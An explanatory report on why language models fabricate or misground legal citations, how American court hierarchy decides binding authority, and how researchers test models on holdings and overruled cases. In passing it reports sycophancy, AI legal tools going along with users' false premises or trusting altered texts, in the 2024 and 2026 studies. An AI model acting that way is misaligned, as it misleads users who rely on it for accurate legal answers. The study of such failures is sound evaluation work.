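# Teaching language models to weigh sources by authority and check that citations support claims

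## What gives a source authority, and when does a citation support a claim?

A citation points the reader to the support for a statement. Law and science both depend on citations because few readers have the time or training to check a statement from scratch. American lawyers who cite a case also represent to the court that the case supports their statement. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) notes that professional rules require them to verify this before they file.

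Large language models now draft a good deal of text with citations, and they can produce a correctly formatted reference whether or not the source exists. Readers therefore need to check whether each cited source exists, whether it supports the specific statement it is cited for, and how much it counts towards settling the matter.

A database lookup is usually enough to check whether a source exists. Checking whether it supports a claim takes more work, because someone has to read it. Judging how much weight it should carry is harder still, because that requires knowledge of a legal system or a research field, and much of that knowledge isn't in the source.

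### Whether the source exists

A fabricated citation refers to a source that does not exist. The problem became widely known in 2023, when a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) has since identified more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. They also appear in scholarly reference lists. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes "phantom references" that have the right format, fit their context and are almost indistinguishable from real ones unless someone looks them up.

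A citation lookup should confirm that the database number belongs to the cited case. In a Pennsylvania case that Liu and colleagues describe, a lawyer cited a 2019 state court decision under a number that belongs to a different case, from a federal court in New York. Checking only that the number led to a case would have missed the mismatch.

How often models fabricate citations depends heavily on the model and the task. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight versions of ChatGPT released between late 2023 and late 2025, and counted citations with nonexistent cases or mismatched names. The early GPT-3.5 versions made these errors in around 25% of their citations, the best GPT-4o version of mid-2024 in 1.23%, and the later GPT-5.1 in 6.57%. The strongest models of late 2026 do far better on at least one kind of source, statutes. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and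 Chaksangchaichot, 2026) put questions from decided Thai cases to 33 models and checked every statute section they cited from memory. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one section out of 4,940, while Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a small model with openly available weights, invented 53%. The two tests differ in country, task and type of source, so newer models alone may not explain the gap between GPT-5.1's 6.57% and Claude Fable 5.2's one in 4,940.

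### Whether the source supports the claim

A source supports a claim when the cited passage, read in context, establishes it. A misgrounded citation points to a real source that does not support the claim. The term comes from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford-led study of commercial legal research tools. The study gives the example of a correct statement that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, cited to *Miranda v. Arizona*, the 1966 decision on the warnings police must give to suspects. It also applies the term to sources from the wrong jurisdiction. Limiting the term to sources that don't support the claim is more useful, because a case from the wrong jurisdiction may support the claim and be unsuitable only because the court at hand need not follow it.

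Real misgrounded citations are seldom as obvious as *Miranda*. Verma reproduces one from a court filing that cited *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a 2003 decision, for a quotation about a lawyer's duty to monitor compliance. The volume and page were correct, and the quotation matches principles from the wider series of *Zubulake* rulings, but the quoted words appear nowhere in that opinion. A hurried reader who knew the field would probably have accepted it.

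Reading in context matters a great deal in law because judges recount the facts and both sides' arguments before they decide. An opinion therefore contains many sentences that the court never endorsed. When Magesh and colleagues tested Westlaw's AI research tool in May 2024, it wrongly reported that the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in what they made inside the online game Second Life. The opinion contains words to that effect, but the court was describing what the company had announced. A program that compared the claim only with the nearest matching sentence would have approved it.

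Entailment is stricter than support because it requires that the proposition be true if the passage is true. A report that 62 of 100 patients recovered entails that more than half of them did. Legal support is often looser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* discusses a case in which a court held a manufacturer liable after a person fell ill from drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail inside. A lawyer might cite that case to argue that the maker of a contaminated tin of soup is also liable. The case doesn't entail that claim, but it may support it, depending on how general the court's reasoning was. The reasoning might apply only to drinks, to anything people consume, or to any article that can injure when carelessly made. Determining which requires reading the whole judgment, and sometimes the answer is still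 unclear.

Verma similarly notes that legal argument often relies on analogy, so two passages can discuss the same doctrine and support different propositions. A checker will therefore reject some good legal citations if it requires entailment, and accept bad ones if it requires only a shared topic.

### How much the source counts

Lawyers divide sources into primary and secondary. Primary sources are the law itself: constitutions, statutes, regulations and court decisions. Secondary sources, such as textbooks and law review articles, describe the law or comment on it. Scientists use the same two terms, but their primary sources report original research and their secondary sources review it. A good scientific review may deserve more weight than any single study it covers, whereas a legal textbook never outranks the statute it explains.

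In the United States, the general order of legal authority starts with the Constitution. Statutes passed by Congress must conform to it, and courts can refuse to apply one that does not. Agencies issue regulations under powers that statutes give them, and must stay within those powers. Agency guidance ranks below regulations. It states how an agency reads the law or will apply it, and lacks the force of law. Gray (2014) describes a dispute in which a man named Moore wanted a new hearing because the Social Security Administration had broken its own internal manual. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the manual "does not have the force and effect of law" and declined to review the breach. Appeals courts have split over that manual, so the line between binding law and guidance can be less clear than this order suggests. Scholarly and professional commentary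 ranks last. The states have their own constitutions, statutes and regulations, which give way to valid federal law where the two conflict.

A court decision's place in this order depends partly on the text it interprets. Congress can undo a court's reading of a statute by amending the statute, but it cannot undo a reading of the Constitution by passing a statute. The decision's place also depends on which court is considering it. A source is binding authority for a court that must follow it on the question at hand, and persuasive authority for a court that may follow it if it finds the reasoning good.

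In *Hart v. Massanari* (2001), a Ninth Circuit decision, Judge Kozinski explained the difference between binding and persuasive authority. On an open question, American judges consult rulings from lower courts, other states and other countries, as well as textbooks and law reviews, and may agree with any or none of them. When there is binding authority, they must follow it. A precedential Ninth Circuit opinion binds federal trial judges in California but is only persuasive in New York, where their colleagues can decline to follow it. Whether a decision is binding therefore depends on which court is applying it, under detailed rules about which courts bind which, and nobody can tell from the document alone.

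The only part of a binding decision that later courts must follow is its holding, the legal ruling that was necessary to decide the case. A remark that the decision did not need is a dictum (plural dicta), and later courts are free to ignore it. Suppose the judges in the ginger beer case had added that the café owner would have been liable as well, although nobody had asked them to decide that. A lawyer who cited this dictum as a ruling would overstate its authority, even while quoting it accurately. Judges rarely label their holdings. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, later readers have to work out the holding from the court's discussion, and the exact wording of a court's own summary of its ruling is not binding.

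A decision or provision must also be good law, meaning that no court or legislature has overruled, reversed, repealed or superseded it on the point cited. *Disfavored Supreme Court Precedent in the Lower Federal Courts* notes, in discussing the overturning of *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 abortion decision, that lower courts stop following a Supreme Court precedent once the Court expressly overturns it. The text of *Roe* did not change when it was overturned, and its new legal status is recorded in other documents.

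The correct answer to a legal question may depend on an earlier version of the law. Akarajaradwong and colleagues give the example of a Thai woman who claimed an old-age payment after her insured sister died. The Supreme Court of Thailand refused the claim in 2014 because the section then in force did not list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. A model that applies the current text to the 2014 dispute gets the case wrong, even though it cites a real section and reads it correctly.

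Other legal systems order their sources differently. The United Kingdom has no single written constitution that ranks above its statutes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lawyers in some countries cite earlier cases to the court, but the court may justify its decision only by legislation and similar materials.

### Authority and reliability

In everyday speech, an authoritative source is one that is likely to be right, but a legal source can also have authority because it is binding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes theoretical from practical authority. A court decision has theoretical authority when the circumstances in which it was made, such as able judges, good arguments and enough time, give reasons to believe it is correct. It has practical authority when it partly makes the law, so that later courts must follow it whether or not it was correct.

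In *Hutto v. Davis* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court said that lower federal courts must follow its precedents "no matter how misguided" their judges think them. Kozinski cites a 1988 Ninth Circuit case in which the judges agreed that the man before them deserved better treatment from the government but wrote that precedent left them no discretion to provide it.

In Kozinski's account, eighteenth-century English judges treated an earlier opinion as evidence of what the law was, much as an experiment is evidence of a law of nature. A judge who thought the earlier court was wrong could say so and decide the other way. Strict binding precedent emerged only over the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, after courts had acquired a clear hierarchy and publishers had begun to print reliable reports of their decisions.

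Science still works on the evidential model. Researchers don't have to accept an earlier study's result, and a famous author or journal is at most a reason to expect the result to be right. Medicine and neighbouring fields rank studies by design, because some designs rule out more sources of error than others. Systematic reviews of randomised trials usually rank highest, followed by single randomised trials, then observational studies, and finally case reports and expert opinion. This ranking is a presumption, and a careful observational study can outweigh a badly run trial.

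A model that preferred the best-reasoned or most common view among its sources would behave sensibly in science but make an error in law. Ten sound scientific studies should normally prevail over one weaker study that disagrees, whereas one binding court decision prevails over ten better-argued opinions from courts elsewhere. Kozinski concedes that this has a drawback, because the first appeals panel to publish an opinion on an issue sets the law for its whole circuit, even if the lawyers argued the point badly.

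### What retrieval fixes

The standard remedy for fabricated citations is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A search component picks out documents that seem relevant to the question from a collection, and the language model uses them to write its answer. Magesh and colleagues compare this to an open-book exam. The model can take its citations from the documents it is given, which removes most of the reason for inventing them. Legal publishers advertised their early RAG products as avoiding "hallucinations", false statements that a model presents as fact.

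Magesh and colleagues tested three of these products between March and May 2024 with just over 200 legal questions. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI gave false or misgrounded answers to more than 17% of them, and Westlaw's tool did so for about a third. Those rates apply to the models of that time, but the causes are less dated. Search components mostly choose documents by text similarity, so they can return a case from the wrong jurisdiction or one that is no longer good law. The model can also misread the documents it receives. When the researchers asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI offered a real case by another judge. The researchers also note that a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would never cite a nonexistent case, so citing only real cases does not show that a tool's citations support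 its claims.

The newest results support the same conclusion. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave their models a search tool, the 13 proprietary models invented almost no sections. The best of them cited 69 to 88% of the sections the court had relied on, but only 39 to 61% of the sections they cited were among the court's. These figures measure agreement with the court, not whether the citations support the claims, and extra citations to related law lowered the answers' grades only slightly. Still, there is considerable room for error in choosing sources even when models rarely invent them.

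### One sentence with three citations

Suppose a lawyer writes this to a federal trial court in California:

> The Constitution forbids a federal court of appeals from issuing decisions that do not bind later panels. *Graham v. Nyquist* (1974); *Miranda v. Arizona*, 384 U.S. 436 (1966); *Anastasoff v. United States*, 223 F.3d 898 (8th Cir. 2000).

Liu and colleagues found a Nevada case in which a litigant without a lawyer had cited *Graham v. Nyquist*, a case that does not exist. A database search is enough to show this, because it returns no results.

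*Miranda* is a real case, and RAG could well have retrieved it from a genuine database. But it is about police questioning and doesn't address which appeals decisions bind whom, so the citation is misgrounded. Anyone who opens the case will see this. If the lawyer had cited a real decision that discussed non-binding opinions without ruling on the Constitution, someone would have had to read it closely to find the same defect.

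*Anastasoff* is a real case, and its holding supports the lawyer's argument. A panel of the Eighth Circuit held that the court's own rule denying binding force to unpublished decisions violated the Constitution. But the decision could not bind courts in California, which is outside the Eighth Circuit, and it no longer binds courts within the circuit because the full Eighth Circuit vacated it when the dispute became moot. Kozinski accepted that it kept some persuasive force. A judge who was not bound by other precedent on the question could have adopted its reasoning.

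The lawyer has left out *Hart v. Massanari*, which is binding authority on the question for the judge in California. In *Hart*, the court examined *Anastasoff* at length and held the opposite. The two opinions share a subject and most of their vocabulary, so a search by textual similarity would probably return both. The judge must follow *Hart*, even if the argument in *Anastasoff* seems better.

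## Do models know which courts bind which?

*Hart v. Massanari* bound the federal judge in California, but neither it nor *Anastasoff* would have bound a judge in Chicago. To rank legal sources, a model needs to know which court will decide the question and which other courts' decisions bind that court. Commercial research tools made some obvious mistakes about this in 2024. Newer tests mostly measure related skills instead, so it is hard to say how often current models still make these mistakes.

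### The rules as a procedure

The United States has a federal court system, and each state has its own. Federal trials take place in district courts. Appeals go to the courts of appeals, usually called circuits, and the U.S. Supreme Court is above them all. Most circuits cover a group of states. Illinois is in the Seventh Circuit, with Indiana and Wisconsin. Each state system has trial courts and a highest court, usually with an appeals court in between.

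To find out whether a passage binds, a lawyer can work through five questions:

1. Which court will decide the case?
2. Does the question concern federal or state law? One lawsuit can raise both, so the lawyer has to ask this for each issue. Since *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938), federal courts deciding a question of state law have had to follow the state's highest court on what that law is.
3. Where does the court that issued the opinion stand in relation to the deciding court? On a federal question, an opinion can bind if it comes from a court further up the same line of appeal. A court on the same level, or in another circuit, can only persuade.
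4. Did the court issue the opinion as a precedent? Federal appeals courts decide most of their cases in "unpublished" opinions, the kind at issue in *Hart* and *Anastasoff*. Anyone can read them online, but they do not bind later courts.
5. Is the passage a holding?

The lawyer must also check that the decision is still good law, which the next section takes up.

Suppose a federal district judge in Chicago has to decide whether the Americans with Disabilities Act requires an employer to help an employee whose disability makes commuting difficult. Five courts have ruled on this exact question in published opinions that are still good law. Because the Act is federal, the judge must follow the U.S. Supreme Court and, where the Supreme Court has not ruled otherwise, the Seventh Circuit.

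The other three opinions are only persuasive. The Ninth Circuit hears no appeals from Illinois. The other district judge sits at the same level, and the Supreme Court observed in *Camreta v. Greene* (2011) that a district judge's decision does not bind even the same judge in a later case. The Illinois Supreme Court is the state's highest court, but its reading of an Act of Congress does not bind federal judges. No rule ranks these three opinions against one another. Most judges would probably give the Ninth Circuit's opinion the most weight because it comes from a panel of appeals judges, but they could prefer a better-argued opinion from the other district judge.

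Now suppose the same judge has to decide whether the maker of a contaminated tin of soup is liable under Illinois law. The Illinois Supreme Court's decisions, which were only persuasive before, are now the highest authority. The U.S. Supreme Court cannot correct that court's reading of Illinois law, but it can decide whether federal law overrides the Illinois rule. As *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes, the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution gives federal law precedence over conflicting state law.

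If the Illinois Supreme Court has never ruled on the point, the federal district judge has to predict how it would rule. A published Seventh Circuit prediction generally binds the judge until the Illinois court rules differently. Decisions by the Ninth Circuit and the other district judge remain persuasive, but the other district judge's may now be the better guide because that judge has probably handled far more Illinois law.

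| Source | Federal question | Question of Illinois law |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Supreme Court | Binding | Binding only on whether federal law overrides the Illinois rule |
| Seventh Circuit | Binding, unless the U.S. Supreme Court has ruled otherwise | Generally binding as a prediction, until the Illinois Supreme Court rules otherwise |
| Ninth Circuit | Persuasive | Persuasive |
| Another district judge | Persuasive | Persuasive |
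| Illinois Supreme Court | Persuasive | Binding |

A model that ranked courts by prestige would put the U.S. Supreme Court first for both questions. That ranking would work fairly well for the disability question, though it would give the model no reason to prefer the Seventh Circuit to the Ninth, and it would produce the wrong answer to the soup question. The right ranking also depends on which state's law applies. If the judge in Chicago had to apply Indiana law because the accident happened there, the Indiana Supreme Court would take the Illinois court's place.

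### A formal version

Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, turned rules of this kind into precise definitions. They want to check whether programs that predict which side will win a civil case respect binding precedent in each prediction. A modal logic extends ordinary logic with operators such as "from now on, always". They need these operators because precedent depends on the order in which courts decided cases.

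They describe a jurisdiction by a set of courts and two relations. *H* holds between two courts when the first ranks above the second, and *B* holds when the first court's decisions bind the second. For common-law systems they assume that

*H* ⊆ *B* ⊆ *H* ∪ *I*

where *I* pairs every court with itself. The left half means that a higher court always binds the courts below it. The right half means that the only other court that can bind a court is itself, and some courts are not bound even by their own decisions.

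A case *s′* is a precedent for a new case *s* in favour of an outcome, say a win for the plaintiff, if it came before *s*, had that outcome, and is relevant to *s* on its facts. A precedent is potentially binding if the court that decided it has binding power over the court deciding *s*. Di Florio and colleagues leave open what makes a case relevant, since theories of legal reasoning differ on this.

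A potentially binding precedent can lose its force in two ways. A court may overrule it by deciding a later relevant case the other way, but only if that court is a higher one, or is the same court and not bound by its own decisions. The precedent may also have been decided *per incuriam* ("through lack of care"), which in English law means that it went against a binding precedent without the authority to do so.

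The exceptions interact. A *per incuriam* decision cannot overrule anything, and a court may depart from a precedent that another court has already overruled. The status of one case can therefore depend on a chain of others, and applying the definitions means checking each case in that chain until none remain. A court may disregard its own *per incuriam* decisions but must still follow those of a higher court.

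A precedent is binding if none of these exceptions applies. If two binding precedents conflict, the one from the higher court prevails, or the later one if both come from the same court.

In Di Florio and colleagues' worked example, the English High Court has six relevant earlier cases before it, of which plaintiffs won four and defendants won two. Two of the six came from county courts, which bind no other court. The UK Supreme Court decided one for the plaintiff but later overruled that decision in a case the defendant won. A lower court then ignored the later ruling and found for another plaintiff, so its decision was *per incuriam*. The two remaining cases are a plaintiff's win in a lower court and the Supreme Court's later decision for a defendant, so the High Court must find for the defendant. A program that followed the majority of the six cases would have predicted a win for the plaintiff.

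The definitions work for the disability question in Chicago but fail on the soup question. The Illinois Supreme Court cannot reverse a federal judge, so it does not rank above one in *H*, and the formula therefore rules out its binding one. Yet it does bind the judge on Illinois law. The formula fails because *B* links two courts whatever the question, while in the United States whether one court binds another also depends on the question. Di Florio and colleagues acknowledge that binding force can vary with context and plan a more sophisticated relation. An American version would need at least a three-place relation, in which one court binds another on a given type of question.

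It would need other changes too. *B* assigns binding force to courts rather than to individual opinions, so it cannot distinguish a published Seventh Circuit opinion from an unpublished one. The preference for the later decision is also wrong in several federal circuits, where the earlier of two conflicting panel decisions prevails because the second panel had no power to depart from the first.

### What research tools got wrong in 2024

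Di Florio and colleagues tested no models. The fullest record of how AI tools handle court rank in practice is still the study of commercial legal research products by Magesh and colleagues, though its data are now more than two years old. They preregistered the design and questions with an outside registry on 22 March 2024, before running the evaluation, which guards against the suspicion that they picked questions the tools happened to fail.

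Of the 202 questions, 80 were general legal research, including questions from practice bar exams. Seventy were about the law in a particular place or time, such as disagreements between circuits. Another 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research searched large collections of cases and statutes, while Ask Practical Law AI searched only articles by its publisher's lawyers. The researchers also ran GPT-4 without search, and it gave false or misgrounded answers more often than the three products did.

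They scored every answer by hand. An answer counted as accurate if it was correct and its main claims cited valid, applicable sources. It was incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source. It was a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim or did not apply. Another scorer, working only from the written criteria, re-scored 48 answers and agreed with the original scorers on 85% of them.

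The researchers then sorted the hallucinations by cause: poor retrieval, inapplicable authority (the wrong jurisdiction, court or statute, or a source that was no longer good law), bad reasoning about suitable documents, and sycophancy, which means going along with a user's mistake. A hallucination could have several causes.

| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
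| Accurate answers | 65% | 42% | 20% |
| Incomplete answers | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinations | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| *Share of hallucinations involving:* | | | |
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Sycophancy | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate largely because it did not fully answer most questions. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave it more chances to be wrong.

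Multiplying the rows suggests that inapplicable authority figured in roughly 6% of all Lexis+ AI answers (38% of the 17% that were hallucinations), 8% of those from Westlaw's tool and 6% of those from Ask Practical Law AI. The study gives no separate rate for mistakes about court rank, because the category also covers wrong statutes and overruled cases, and some mistakes about rank were probably counted as reasoning errors. The examples do show what mistakes about rank look like.

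In the crudest error, Westlaw's tool reported that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed *Millbrook v. United States*, a U.S. Supreme Court decision on federal law. No state court can reverse the U.S. Supreme Court, and the Nebraska court had not cited the case.

Lexis+ AI applied a trial court standard to appeals courts. It cited an opinion from a Nevada district court, which is a state trial court, where the judge had recited the standard for awarding lawyers' fees. Its answer was that appeals courts could change a fee award as long as they gave reasons, without finding that the trial judge had abused their discretion.

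Westlaw's tool mixed up two groups of judges on the same court. Panels of three judges decide most federal appeals, and a larger group can then rehear a case "en banc", acting for the full court. In a Ninth Circuit case about the interest on clients' money that lawyers hold in pooled accounts, a panel held that diverting this interest to charity was automatically a taking of property under the Fifth Amendment. The en banc court overruled the panel on that issue. The tool described the panel's ruling correctly but attributed it to the en banc court.

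The most revealing mistake was about what link employees must prove between taking family or medical leave and being punished by their employer. Lexis+ AI answered that the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, had not definitively ruled on this, and set out two competing standards. It cited *Lapham v. Walgreen Co.*, the Eleventh Circuit's own controlling decision, for one standard and older lower-court rulings for the other. Its search had found the right case, and every case it cited was real, but it treated a binding decision as one view among several, as a reader might sensibly treat a study that conflicts with others.

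LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after these tests. The researchers also chose hard questions to test the publishers' claims that they had solved the problem, so the rates don't describe ordinary use.

### The Vals study of 2025

The legal research edition of *VLAIR*, published in October 2025 by the benchmarking company Vals AI, tested ChatGPT and three specialist legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. It included none of the products that Magesh and colleagues had tested earlier, so the two studies cannot show a trend. In July 2025, Vals AI gave the products 200 questions from American law firms, and later discarded one question as faulty. Practising lawyers answered the same questions using any research tool they liked except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians then scored the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

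Accuracy made up 50% of the score, "authoritativeness" 40%, and clarity and presentation 10%. The AI products scored between 74 and 78% overall and the lawyers 69%. On accuracy, ChatGPT and the average legal product both reached 80%. On authoritativeness, the legal products averaged six points higher than ChatGPT. Vals AI attributes this lead to proprietary databases, which seems right. The lead is weaker evidence that the legal products understood court rank any better.

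One reason is how Vals AI defined the criterion. An answer earned all three points if it cited the sources in the law firm's model answer, and additional relevant and valid sources did not count against it. It earned two points if its sources were relevant and valid but weaker. A weaker source could be a decision by a lower court where a higher one had also ruled, a decision by a court whose rulings were not binding, a draft bill, or an amended law. A product that always cited relevant persuasive cases and never the binding one could therefore score 67% on authoritativeness. The scale also doesn't measure whether the answer identifies which of its cases are binding.

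The prompts also largely settled the second step in the procedure, whether to look for federal or state law. Because some products let users filter by jurisdiction, Vals AI ended its questions with instructions such as "Search California primary law to answer this question." Vals AI acknowledges that it may therefore not have fully tested the products' ability to find sources.

Some questions did not name a court. One asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over non-profit organisations, and the model answer cited a statute, a Supreme Court decision and a 1975 Seventh Circuit decision. A product could find all three sources, but nobody could have said whether the Seventh Circuit decision was binding, because it binds a federal judge in Chicago but not one in San Francisco.

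Vals AI also reports that scores were 14 points lower on average when a question involved the law of more than one jurisdiction. But there were only 14 such questions, and ChatGPT's average did not fall. One question asked for a survey of all 50 states, and Counsel Stack timed out on it. A single zero in place of a typical score would lower an average over 14 questions by five or six points. The drop may well be real for some products, but it probably reflects difficulty gathering law from many places more than difficulty knowing which court outranks which.

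### Tests from 2026

Researchers have tested newer models on some of the five steps. In October 2026, *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested ten models on the last step, recognising a holding, with a dataset called CaseHOLD. American judges often follow a citation with a short note in brackets that states what the cited case held. CaseHOLD removes the note and asks the model to pick the correct one from five candidates. The best model chose correctly 88% of the time.

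Demir then made the task more like real citation checking. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, he replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, and he let the models answer that none of the holdings fitted. Gemini 3.8 Flash picked a wrong holding in 38% of the altered items, and the older GPT-4o-mini did so in 86%. The most cautious model was Jev, one of a new type that returns a probability for each option and writes no text. It picked a wrong holding in 30% of the altered items, but it also answered "none" in 26% of the items that still included the correct holding. Every model that generates text made that second error in fewer than 8% of cases.

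Demir mostly used inexpensive models and ran those with adjustable reasoning at the lowest setting above none, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better. The task also doesn't require knowledge of court rank, because a model could match every holding to its citation without knowing whether any of the holdings binds the judge who cited it.

Other 2026 work touches on rank from different directions:

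- *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) has models classify court decisions from several countries. Within the same category, accuracy differed by up to 14 points depending on the level of the court, sometimes in favour of higher courts and sometimes of lower ones. This suggests that models find some courts' documents harder to classify, which is a separate matter from ranking them.
- Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, tested how well models understand the effect of one piece of European Union legislation on another. They also altered the legal texts that they gave the models, for instance by changing which provision took priority. The models, which included Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open ones, tended to trust the altered texts, and larger models did so more. Court opinions were not part of the test, but a model with this habit might also believe a brief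 that misstates which court controls.
- Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues (2026), in *CanLegalRAGBench*, built a set of 532 legal questions that state the user's province, together with a collection of decisions from many Canadian courts. These are good ingredients for a test of rank. But the researchers acknowledge that their evaluation largely ignored the precedential value of the courts.

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) make the clearest proposal for filling the gap in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*. They argue that evaluators should judge each important claim against both its source and its legal context, including the court and the date. This resembles the three-place relation needed to answer the soup question. They want evaluators to record different types of failure separately, including "authority status", such as presenting a trial court's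 ruling as controlling law, and "jurisdiction", meaning law from the wrong court system or country. They predict that existing measures miss many authority-status errors in particular, because those measures often do not test whether a source is binding.

One of their examples shows why the context matters. Someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A model could accurately quote a federal rule that sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases. But the next paragraph of that rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party, so the user would get the wrong deadline from a real and relevant source.

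Taranukhin and Shwartz have not yet measured any model this way. For their pilot, they wrote 18 answers to six questions themselves to test whether their labels worked. They suggest isolating court rank by keeping the source in view, changing the jurisdiction or the court, and checking whether the answer changes as it should. For the Chicago judge, this would mean giving a model the same five opinions on the disability question but moving the judge to San Francisco. The Ninth Circuit's decision should then become binding and the Seventh Circuit's merely persuasive.

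## Can models tell whether a precedent is still good law?

The Ninth Circuit's decision would bind the judge in San Francisco only if it were still good law. Models from 2025 often failed to recognise that a case had been overruled, even when researchers gave them the overruling opinion. One commercial tool in the 2024 tests by Magesh and colleagues cited an overruled case as good law. Researchers have barely tested models on the harder task that lawyers usually face, which is to start with the old case and find out what later courts and legislatures have done to it.

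### How a decision loses force

A decision can lose force in four main ways. A higher court can reverse it on appeal, which changes the result of the same case. A court with the power to do so can overrule it in a different case, sometimes decades later. A legislature can supersede it by changing the law the court interpreted. A later court can limit it to its facts, so that the ruling remains valid but applies only to circumstances very close to the original ones.

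Supersession is easy to miss because no court has to announce it. In *Ledbetter v. Goodyear* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the time limit for challenging discriminatory pay ran from the original pay decision. Congress changed the statute in 2009 so that each new paycheck restarts the time limit. The Court never overruled *Ledbetter*, so a search for an overruling would find nothing.

When courts limit a case without overruling it, its status can stay unclear for years. *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) upheld limits on the President's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, courts first applied it broadly to independent agencies, and later cases narrowed it and questioned it in dicta. According to Ballotpedia, the Supreme Court struck down similar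 protections at two other agencies in 2020 and 2021 without fully discarding *Humphrey's*. During those years, a lawyer could still rely on it for the Federal Trade Commission but not for an agency with a single director.

On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court majority wrote in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026): "If anything more is left of *Humphrey's*, we overrule it." But the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) points out that the Court left open whether similar protections survive for the Tax Court.

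An opinion can also be overruled only in part. *Booth v. Maryland* (1987) barred juries from considering two kinds of evidence when deciding whether to impose a death sentence: evidence about the victim and the family's loss, and the family's opinions about the crime, the defendant and the right sentence. In *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), the Supreme Court overruled only the ban on the first kind. An Oklahoma court later treated all of *Booth* as overruled, and the Supreme Court corrected that error in *Bosse v. Oklahoma* (2016). As with *Roe*, this later history does not appear in the text of the original opinion.

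### What a citator records

Lawyers check whether a case is still good law in a citator, a database that records how later cases have treated it. The main American citators are Shepard's on Lexis, KeyCite on Westlaw and BCite on Bloomberg Law. Demir and Canbaz (2025) explain in *Validate Your Authority* that these services employ legal editors to analyse later opinions. The editors attach a label such as "overruled by", "criticized by" or "distinguished by" to the link between two cases. A court distinguishes a case when it finds that the case does not apply because its facts differ in an important way. The service then summarises the labels with a coloured flag. A red flag in KeyCite means the case is no longer good law on at least one point, which may not be the point the lawyer cares about.

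The labels record an editor's interpretation, and often don't use the court's own wording. For NJLLA's *Three citators*, a small test, New Jersey law librarians looked up 30 cases that a later court had at least partly rejected with the words "we disapprove". Shepard's flagged the rejection in 29 of them, and labelled 27 of those "overruled".

Citators also disagree with one another. Niedringhaus (2019), in *Is it a "Good" Case?*, reviewed the law librarian Paul Hellyer's comparison of the three services on 357 pairs of cases. In every pair, at least one service had labelled the later case's treatment of the earlier one as negative, but all three did so in only 53. The sample left out pairs that no service had flagged, so agreement across all citations is certainly higher. Still, a lawyer who relies on one service may miss a warning that another would give. Niedringhaus adds that one mistaken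 label can lead to further mistakes elsewhere in the database.

### Labelling how a later case treats an earlier one

Demir and Canbaz tested whether language models could do the editors' work. They started from Hellyer's corrected labels, left out pairs on which reasonable experts might disagree, and got the later opinion for 239 pairs from a free public database. They used 16 labels for kinds of negative treatment and one neutral label, and also sorted the labels into five broader groups. Where Hellyer had accepted more than one label for a pair, a model could choose any of them.

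On the five groups, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose an acceptable label for 79% of the pairs. GPT-5-mini reached 76%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 73% and the open model Qwen3 30B 69%, each with its best prompt. On the detailed labels, GPT-5-mini did best with 68%. Most of the pairs belonged to one group, which makes these scores less impressive. A program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would have scored about 65% on the five groups.

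The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash varied a great deal between groups:

| Group | Typical labels | Pairs | Share of these pairs found | Share of the model's labels that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalidated | Overruled, reversed | 30 | 70% | 84% |
| Criticised or questioned | Criticised, disagreed with | 49 | 55% | 79% |
| Limited or distinguished | Distinguished, not followed | 156 | 80% | 95% |
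| Conflict noted | Among conflicting authorities | 16 | 75% | 35% |
| Neutral | Cited without negative treatment | 10 | 50% | 33% |

The first row matters most to a lawyer. The model missed nine of the 30 pairs in which the later opinion overruled or reversed the earlier case, or recognised that another court had done so.

Some of the other errors are more forgivable. In 1990, a bankruptcy court in Illinois wrote that the rule in *In re Matthews*, a 1984 Ninth Circuit decision, led to "unintended and inequitable results", and declined to follow it. The model answered "criticised", but the correct label was "not followed". Demir and Canbaz accept that both labels are defensible.

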